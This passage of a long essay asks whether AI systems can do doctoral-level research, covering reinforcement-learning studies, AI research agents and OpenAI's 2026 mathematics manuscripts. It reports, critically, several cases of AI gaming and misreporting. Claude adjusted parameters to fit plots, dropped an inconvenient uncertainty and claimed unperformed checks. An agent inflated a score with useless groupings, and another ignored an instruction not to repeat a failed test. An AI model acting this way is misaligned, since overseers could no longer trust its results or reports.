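Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the method. As their program writes an answer, it repeatedly picks a random place in the text so far, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on its probability under the base model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, ordinary sampling from one Qwen base model was right 49.6% of the time. A low temperature raised this to 69.0% and power sampling to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, outside the subject of the reinforcement learning, power sampling did slightly better than the trained model. Power sampling used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A 2026 follow-up, whose title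 also begins *Reasoning with Sampling*, improves the method by rewriting from points where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier finding that Qwen models got better at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so this training, too, must have brought out an ability the models already had. Random rewards did not improve the scores of OLMo 3, another model family, which is a good reason not to generalise from Qwen alone.

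This explanation fits the results on harder problems less well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small Qwen base model on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling, with the same limit on length, was no better than always taking the most likely token. They then had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% by itself.

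This result supports both sides. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was on the right path. But it rarely got onto that path by itself, and the other 4% of tokens changed what followed, for example by making the solutions almost twice as long. To me this looks like a real but small addition that depends heavily on what the model had already learned from prediction.

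### Skills the base model lacked

Yue and colleagues tested particular models and training methods, and other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL (2025), which reported that it could do so on puzzles where the base model did poorly. Such puzzles might still resemble something in the training text, so Sun and colleagues made up a programming language in which no model could have read a program, basing it on an old computer game about sorting robots.

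Their starting model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, failed all 100 test problems even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve it, because every attempt scored zero. So they first gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed, which led to an occasional complete success. They then rewarded only complete success. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply until the model could solve every test problem. In a separate set of tasks about bouncing balls, training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of familiar skills, but not reliably to problems that needed an unconventional approach.

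Clay and colleagues show why the partial credit matters, using the much simpler task of producing a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do it reliably, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. With a reward for getting closer to the quotation, even models that almost never produced it could learn to do so.

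*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved accuracy when the models had one attempt at each problem, but not when they had 128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, improved both, even on problems with up to 20. Reinforcement learning could also build on the models' earlier exposure to a kind of situation if 1% of the original training text described it, but 0.1% was too little.

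This explains why Yue and colleagues saw no new ability on standard mathematics, which base models' training data covers extensively. Other work supports the idea that new skills come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that models could learn to combine existing skills during reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that this works only if the model has the component skills first. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial language of symbols in which every training example was known. After training with only a right-or-wrong reward, its model solved new problems that the original predictor rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

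A little outside help can also extend the range of ordinary mathematics problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them before continuing with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five starting models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Some of the gain may have come from the teacher, so this is weaker evidence that a model can extend its range by itself.

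### What many attempts cannot show

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as correct answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random has a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check for lucky guesses. They looked at the hardest AIME problems that the base model had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. They also point out that a program is nearly impossible to get through all its tests by luck. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain their main result, although they could check only a small sample by hand.

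The pass@k score also reveals little about how a model solves a problem. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The structure of its solutions showed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reuse parts of calculations in arrangements it hadn't practised. The model learned balanced arrangements first and still had trouble with some lopsided ones, a pattern that pass@k doesn't show.

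A more serious problem is that being able to solve a task eventually means less as tasks get longer. With enough attempts, a program that draws tokens at random would write any thesis, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge for reasoning in general. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete about one project in 38,000. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will complete more than one in three. With a large enough k, the two models would still get the same pass@k score.

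Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in real agents. The base model considered the trained model's individual actions nearly as plausible as its own, but complete successful runs were vastly more probable under the trained model. The gap is a little misleading, because any one long run is improbable and the base model might succeed by a different route. But the trained models also solved more tasks at every number of attempts the researchers tried, unlike in the single-answer tests of Yue and colleagues. (The "base" models here were models before agent training, not necessarily pure text predictors.)

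Even if one of 38,000 attempts at a thesis were good, someone would still have to find it. A proof checker could go through formal proofs in mathematics using some computing time, but examiners would have to read the drafts of a history thesis.

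## What a thesis demands, and how AI research fares outside mathematics

Most subjects have nothing like a proof checker, so a machine writing a thesis in one of them has to choose a question worth answering, learn what others have found, design and run studies, and check the results, as a PhD candidate does. It also has to keep one argument consistent over some 80,000 words (about 107,000 tokens) and explain it to readers who weren't involved. Since 2025 several groups have given AI systems this kind of work, mostly on the scale of a single paper. Nearly all the trials are in machine learning or other work that a computer can do by itself. All of them used models with tools and further training, so they are only indirect evidence about what prediction alone can do.

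### Learning from finished texts

A finished thesis leaves out most of the work that went into it. *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the newest model, argues that language models are bad at long exploratory tasks because they learn from finished books without being shown how those books were written and edited. For example, a textbook writer may notice that the next concept depends on an idea planned for a later chapter. The writer should then revise the outline before writing another word. The published book has the chapters in their new order but no trace of the revision, so a model trained on it has no example of that step. The essay adds that schools teach long multiplication as a procedure, whereas GPT-4 had only picked up arithmetic from text, and it got 3,523 × 5,573 wrong in all ten attempts.

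The essay considers two remedies. One is to train models on records of people at work. Google had trained a coding tool on programmers' edits, and the tool then built up a program from a bare skeleton, much as a programmer would. But such records omit the five minutes a programmer spends thinking. The other remedy is trial and error, which needs some way to score the results. The essay gives the example of a million machine-written novels, whose quality would be hard to judge, and suggests that solutions probably exist but won't come easily. It also expressed doubt that models would learn to talk themselves through long tasks, which now looks mistaken, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do so on problems with checkable answers.

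The point about missing records has held up better. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, note that published papers list the works that researchers cited, but not the ones they read and decided to ignore. Failed attempts mostly go unrecorded too. Trehan and Chopra quote Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 on open mathematical problems and found models too confident in existing methods. Papers rarely explain why the obvious approach fails, so a model has little text to learn this from. The argument applies most strongly to a pure text predictor. Records of AI agents at work, like those NVIDIA used in midtraining, supply some of the missing steps, but they mostly cover tasks such as repairing software, which are much shorter than a doctorate.

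### Choosing a question

In most demonstrations of AI research, people pick the topic and decide which results to show. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, left the specific question to the AI and reported five consecutive runs, however they turned out. One was a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing its result, as the paper discloses. The instructions only pointed the agent towards societal problems that it could study with open data and recent technology, and no human gave it research advice. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6.1, wrote at least 15 candidate questions per run, got a critique of the best five from another model, and chose one. It then had until the 12-hour mark to run the study and write it up. Claude Opus 5.5 reran the study and reviewed the draft, which the agent then revised.

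All five runs produced a complete paper, and the reviewer reproduced the numbers in every draft. One paper was about whether satellite data can detect a year's changes in tree cover, and another was about how to choose training points for a map of small wetlands. These are sensible questions, but the five papers were rather similar. Four used the same kind of satellite data and two used the same wetland inventory, although no run had access to another. Fujimura thinks this is partly because the procedure favoured new technologies with public data.

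Two other AI models then reviewed the final papers and gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, roughly the level of a conference workshop, with low marks for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that the study's design partly gave away its answer. These scores are a rough guide at best, because no human expert graded the papers and nobody had calibrated the AI reviewers against human decisions.

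In earlier runs, the agent's choice of questions depended heavily on a sentence or two from the human. When the instructions set the field as computer science, seven of one agent's 15 questions were about topics such as compression, storage and caching, which it seemed to have taken from the limits on its own computer. After a new sentence suggested societal problems, 14 of the next 15 questions were about those. Doctoral students also find questions close at hand, often in a supervisor's current project, so this result doesn't count heavily against the agent. But it is much harder to choose a question that will still be worth asking in three years than one that a laptop can answer by evening.

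Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who supervised an AI through a research project, calls language models "profoundly creative" in *vibe physics*, an account on Anthropic's website. But he thinks they lack taste, the ability to judge which ideas are likely to lead somewhere before anyone has tried them.

### Knowing the literature

AI systems do better at finding and summarising what others have written. In 2025 Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University spent four days getting Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to research and write an entire dissertation, which came to 400 pages. In *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?*, he says it "blew me away" despite its flaws.

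Only this trial produced a document as long as a thesis. But it is weak evidence of whether the document would pass, because Maynard gave a first impression while still finishing the formatting. Deep Research could not do laboratory work or interview anyone, so any original contribution would have had to come from published material, as Swanson's did. Kucharski, in *The shallowness of Deep Research*, was less impressed by such tools. He found AI-written research proposals generic and unoriginal, with badly chosen and occasionally wrong references. He expected Deep Research's proposals to score a little higher than GPT-4's, but not enough to make a shortlist.

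More recent agents still make less use of the literature than experts do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers liked the agents' literature reviews. But the agents' finished papers had 36 and 16 references, compared with 69 and 52 in the researchers' own, and engaged only shallowly with the works they cited.

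### Designing and running studies

The best-known system that runs its own studies is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *What Does It Mean Now That AI Is Creating Academic Papers?* (Krammer, 2026) reports that it was the subject of a *Nature* paper in March 2026. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the system proposes ideas within a field that people specify and discards any that are too close to published work. It then writes code for an experiment and tries many variations, repairing those that crash and developing the most promising ones. Finally, it writes a paper and reviews it.

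The team sent three of its AI-written papers to a workshop on disappointing results in machine learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were by AI, but not which ones. People had picked the most promising output at each stage but had not edited the three papers. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored well enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The team thought none of its three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

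Acceptance is also an unreliable measure. Kirgis and colleagues point to an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Developers can also now cheaply submit many papers and report only the successes. Krammer describes a system from the Singapore start-up Analemma that wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,100 each.

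Trehan and Chopra reported their failures in more detail. They set up six AI agents for stages such as proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and outlining the paper, while Claude did the programming and most of the writing. People chose four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired those ideas, and helped edit the final text. Three of the four attempts failed. In one, training hit time limits after only 1% of its steps, so the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one that no longer tested the idea. Agents also went ahead with a comparison even though the standard method performed 95% below its published level, which made the result meaningless.

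The fourth attempt found that a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) could fail on better-aligned models. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others out of 254 submissions.

Kirgis and colleagues designed their trial to avoid the problems with peer review. The researchers behind each of two unpublished papers set a question and graded the agent's answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no advice on the research. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out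 of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computers that kept crashing, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses were similar to the researchers' own, but they tested them only on small, hand-made datasets, gave up on them quickly and built their papers around the negative results. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

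Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all of the same failures. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might also do better. Fujimura's agents ran on newer models and finished every study, but they could choose questions that suited them.

Agents do much better when a single number measures success. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations. An agent changes the training program, runs it and keeps the change if the score improves. Engineers had spent four weeks on a system whose six recommendations included the customer's next purchase 3.79% of the time. The agents raised this 1.82-fold, to about 6.9%. They also worked out by themselves how to cover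 5.8 times as many books.

Even so, people had to step in. In one run of 30 experiments, 11 in a row failed because the scoring program ran out of time, and the agent did not work out why. At least six times, an agent tried training for 100 passes through the data, although it had been told that this had already failed and not to test it again. Another agent raised its score by splitting books into groups too small to be useful, until people added a rule against it. Chandran and colleagues say that the agent never questioned whether the score was the right one. A doctoral candidate has to decide what to measure before trying to improve it.

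### How errors add up

LeCun argues that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in a long piece of work. If each step has a probability e of a fatal error, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without one is

(1 − e)^n

With a 0.1% chance of a fatal error per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 5,000-step task less than 1%. If every token in an 80,000-word thesis counted as a step, the chance of success would be practically zero. To have a 50% chance, the model would have to average no more than about one fatal error per 154,000 tokens.

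The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Most tokens can't ruin a thesis. A clumsy synonym, for example, does no harm. It makes more sense to count decisions, such as which control to use in an experiment. The formula also leaves out the possibility of fixing errors later. If checking catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of fatal errors falls to 0.01% per step. A sequence of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 90% of the time, and one of 5,000 steps about 61% of the time.

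A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If it catches nine in ten of them, 5,000 steps succeed 95% of the time. If it catches none, the success rate stays at 61%. So under LeCun's argument, whether a model can write a thesis remains open and depends largely on how well the model can check its own work.

### Checking the results

Schwartz's project provides the most detailed account of an AI being corrected. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons, at a point where the standard approximations break down. He chose a problem that suited a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself. Every leading model failed when he asked for the whole paper in one prompt. So he had three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks and took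 Claude through them using only text prompts, without editing the files or giving it his own calculations.

After three days, Schwartz had a 20-page draft that looked professional. When he read it, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match. In a chart of uncertainties, it had left out one source because the effect looked too large, and then smoothed the curve. The formula that the rest of the paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. It took him hours to confirm this. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it.

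The paper took about two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He considers it a valuable contribution and says other physicists are using it.

Claude could fix most errors once Schwartz pointed them out. It also completed standard checks in about five minutes each, but he had to tell it which ones to do. When Claude looked for errors itself, it tended to stop after finding one, and it sometimes said it had verified results that it hadn't checked. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors that Claude had missed, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms, so their errors are not fully independent.

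The reviewer in Fujimura's trial could rerun the study and read the records, which helped. In the last run, the agent repeated its analysis with shuffled satellite data, as planned. The shuffled data changed the results about as much as the real data did, so the apparent improvement could have been chance, but the agent still reported it in the draft's abstract. The reviewer caught this, and the agent acknowledged in the final paper that it had not established any improvement. Across the five runs, the agents acted at least partly on all 40 of the reviewer's findings. Nobody reviewed the papers again to see whether the changes were good enough.

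In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, finding a fault and knowing what to do about it were separate skills. The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the researchers later raised, and the papers failed all fifteen rounds of self-review. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the papers needed better experiments. Both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

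These observations all come from a few projects. The controlled comparison by Zhu and colleagues is better evidence that training can improve self-correction, but even their trained agents failed the programming task more than half the time after an inserted mistake. Neither kind of evidence shows that models catch nine in ten of their own errors in research.

Outsiders often can't check the work either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had published their code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. An examiner who doubts a figure in a thesis can ask the candidate where it came from, but would have no way to find out for most of these systems.

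### Keeping the argument together and explaining it

A current model can take in a whole thesis at once, but that doesn't make what it writes consistent. A thesis with 200 substantial claims has 19,900 pairs of claims that could contradict each other, and doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Consistency was already a problem in papers much shorter than a thesis. Schwartz found sections Claude had lost track of, inconsistent notation, and formulas that didn't match Claude's own notes. When he used unusual conventions, Claude kept reverting to the textbook ones, even after writing his down. In Trehan and Chopra's trial, the agent that wrote the paper didn't consult the earliest files, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no reason for doing them.

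One remedy is to give the model less to keep track of. Schwartz had Claude write a short summary of every task, which it could look up later. In *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), every agent starts afresh, while an ordinary program stores the solutions and results so far. One agent reads a summary of these and gives the others specific experiments to run.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with systems whose agents carry long histories. In one run of such a system, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents went on to use a billion, repeatedly declaring that their solutions couldn't be improved. They used no tools in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions. On a task about making a program run faster, Zhang and colleagues' method matched the best rival's final result with 93% fewer tokens. But all their tasks had automatic scores, which a thesis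 doesn't have, and a summary can easily leave out details such as a contradiction between a thesis's second and seventh chapters.

Explaining the work was a surprising weakness, given how fluent language models are. David Africa, one of the graders in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the other grader couldn't quickly tell what was important. The agent's paper on personas had no figures in its main text, while the researchers' own paper had 15. The two outside reviewers of Fujimura's papers also gave them low average scores for clarity, 2.3 and 2.0 out of 5. This is probably because explaining research means deciding what to leave out, which takes much the same judgment as choosing a good question.

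A doctoral candidate also has to explain the work in person. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that examiners change an assumption and ask what would fail, or have the candidate reconstruct part of the argument. Schwartz's questioning of Claude came close to this kind of examination. When he asked Claude to verify its formulas, it produced what he calls "plausible-sounding justifications for answers it hadn't actually derived".

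### AI writing in real dissertations

Many doctoral students already leave some of the explaining to AI. Gross and colleagues studied about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between January 2019 and May 2026, and found that 29% of the 2026 dissertations contained AI writing. They ran the abstract of each dissertation through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. They also ran Pangram on a random sample of complete dissertations across fields and years, and confirmed that AI writing in the abstract is a good indicator of AI writing in the rest.

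Detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing, but such mistakes probably explain little of the increase since 2023. This detector found no AI writing in earlier dissertations, written when students had little access to chatbots.

The Chinese news report *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026) puts the share of abstracts with AI writing at 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. The study included abstracts written only partly by AI, but the detector classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, which would be about 26% of all the abstracts from 2026.

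None of this measures how much of the research AI did. A chemist who spent four years in the laboratory and then had a chatbot write the abstract counts as a case of AI writing, while a student who had an agent choose the question and analyse the data, then described the results in their own words, does not. The figure could overstate or understate AI's part in the research. AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, which suggests that some used it to put their own findings into better English.

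Gross and colleagues study the writing because they see it as part of the research. Researchers often discover gaps in their logic or method when they have to state an idea precisely, and a student who delegates the writing may miss them. The career data are consistent with this concern but don't establish it, since students already planning to go into industry may have been more willing to use AI. The difference in careers was clearest among graduates who had been undergraduates in the United States. In that group, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to go into academic work and 16% more likely to go into industry.

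## Thesis-length results in mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems have gone well beyond what a university requires for an ordinary thesis, mostly within a single year. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. In May it shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. It announced ten more results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and released several hundred results at once in October.

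### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not released. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's own count, in which the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model attempted.

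The problems come from most areas of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. One result proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by a long search. Most of the others are arguments that cover infinitely many cases.

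Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole effort cost about $1,000 to $11,000 per problem on the list.

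The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. Those are only the errors found in four days. Published mathematics also contains errors. When the start-up Axiom Math turned the classification of finite simple groups into formal proofs, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

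### What a formal proof settles

An ordinary proof leaves many small steps to the reader. A formal proof spells out every step, so that a program such as Lean can check them all. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. It gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem:

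aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and every n ≥ 3

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a properly written statement but reject any attempted proof. The dangerous mistake is a formal statement that is true but easier to prove than the one in the paper.

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results as of 10 October. On 12 November, Xena estimated that around 45% of the papers had at least some Lean code, but in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. According to Xena, nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, but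 there is no reason to expect the statements to fail such a comparison.

Readers have to rely on ordinary checking for the rest of the papers. OpenAI warned in its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The record so far supports relying on Lean, since Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be retracted by 20 November.

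### A 199-page paper on the zeta function

Two of the October papers are long enough to compare with a thesis. The longer one, at 199 pages, is about the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros, which are the inputs where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These inputs are complex numbers, with a real and an imaginary part. The zeros that matter here all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the real part is always exactly 1/2.

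Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of this strip. The new paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the middle line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip has no zeros. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new limit allows an error of around 10²¹, ignoring constants and logarithms. The Riemann hypothesis would lower this to around 10¹².

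This is also one of the easiest results in the release to trust. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematics library, so there is little room for it to differ from the intended statement. However, according to OpenAI's notes, the result did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of computing.

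### Hilbert's tenth problem in fractions

The other paper is 62 pages long. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in whole numbers. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no such method exists, but the same question about solutions in fractions stayed open. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for instance, has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, and also the solution x = 129/100, y = 383/1000.

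The obvious approach was to find equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. With such equations, a method for fractions would also work for whole numbers. No method for whole numbers can exist, so none could exist for fractions either. Nobody found suitable equations. The paper reaches the negative answer without them, but its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described on 10 October as unconfirmed. An examiner would have to judge two more papers before passing these 62 pages as a thesis.

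### The Riemann hypothesis

News came on 20 November that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers the zeta function and a family of related functions. The 199-page October result, then six weeks old, is a special case of it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 600 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

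Aaronson, a computer scientist, bets that the proof will stand, but he writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. In a comment under his post, Noah Snyder links to an announcement about Alessandro Masullo and raises the possibility that a human had proved the result several months earlier, in a proof about 2% as long.

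### Originality

These results far exceed the doctoral standard for new, publishable knowledge. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who had done one October proof would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

The novelty of the ideas is a more interesting question. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a personal trick of replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from a distant field, ergodic theory. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in another paper. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply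 creative and was stunned by them.

Similarly, the zeta paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Don Swanson reached his idea about fish oil in much the same way, and many good theses apply a known technique where nobody had thought to use it. So these solutions can be original even if their ingredients were already in print.

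That explanation fits some of the other results less well. One is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She says that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code". Aaronson also describes a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The model's answer was the opposite of what most experts expected, so a system that could only average expert opinion would probably have got it wrong.

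Examiners would also ask whose ideas these were. In September OpenAI had published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had also been working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied this. Lean cannot help with such a dispute, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

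### Exposition

An examiner would judge the writing in many of the October papers much more harshly. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, who wrote the Information Age article, found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He told her it was so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, had only glanced at the papers when he wrote to Proofs and Prompts, but their quality seemed to him to vary wildly.

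Moshkovitz's complaints about the Unique Games paper are more specific. She found much of it unclear and many citations irrelevant. It relied on earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results, which an examiner would want to know. She could read the paper only with the help of AI. When she asked Astra, a public OpenAI model, for two basic properties of one construction, it had to piece them together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

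A candidate with a correct proof and an unreadable thesis would probably pass with corrections, the usual result of a British viva, though the corrections might mean rewriting the whole thesis. OpenAI has said that it will improve the exposition and citations in future releases, so the bad writing may be temporary. For now, a mathematician who wants to learn from the October papers has to work out much of what a doctoral candidate would have explained.

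### Who chose the problems, and who could defend the proofs

People had posed these problems, some of them many decades ago, and OpenAI chose which ones to give the model. Wilton objects that the company has not explained how it chose them. This makes the success rate of one in eleven hard to interpret, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4,000 problems were a fair sample of open problems or ones that seemed within reach.

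The model was given its questions for the October papers. An examiner would not fail the papers for that alone, since doctoral students in mathematics often get their first problem from a supervisor. But Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, and the October release is poor evidence of whether the model can do that.

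Under the standard, a candidate should also be able to adjust a project when something unforeseen goes wrong. The model must have abandoned many approaches, but OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the results. For the rest, an examiner would see only the finished proof, not how the model reached it.

The viva would be the hardest part, because it isn't clear who should sit it. OpenAI named no authors, and the day after the release Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Whoever typed the prompt for the Hilbert paper probably couldn't say what would fail if one of the paper's assumptions changed. A model might be able to. Astra's answers to Moshkovitz are a modest sign of this, but Moshkovitz was asking for claims the paper already contained, and a viva goes further.

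Other mathematicians can learn to defend a proof they did not write, and OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences where they can study the major results. Constantin reports in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that the mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Henry Bradford worries about where people with the necessary skill will come from. Becoming a mathematician who can contribute takes years of effort, and bright students may no longer see a reason to make that effort.

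### Why mathematics is favourable ground

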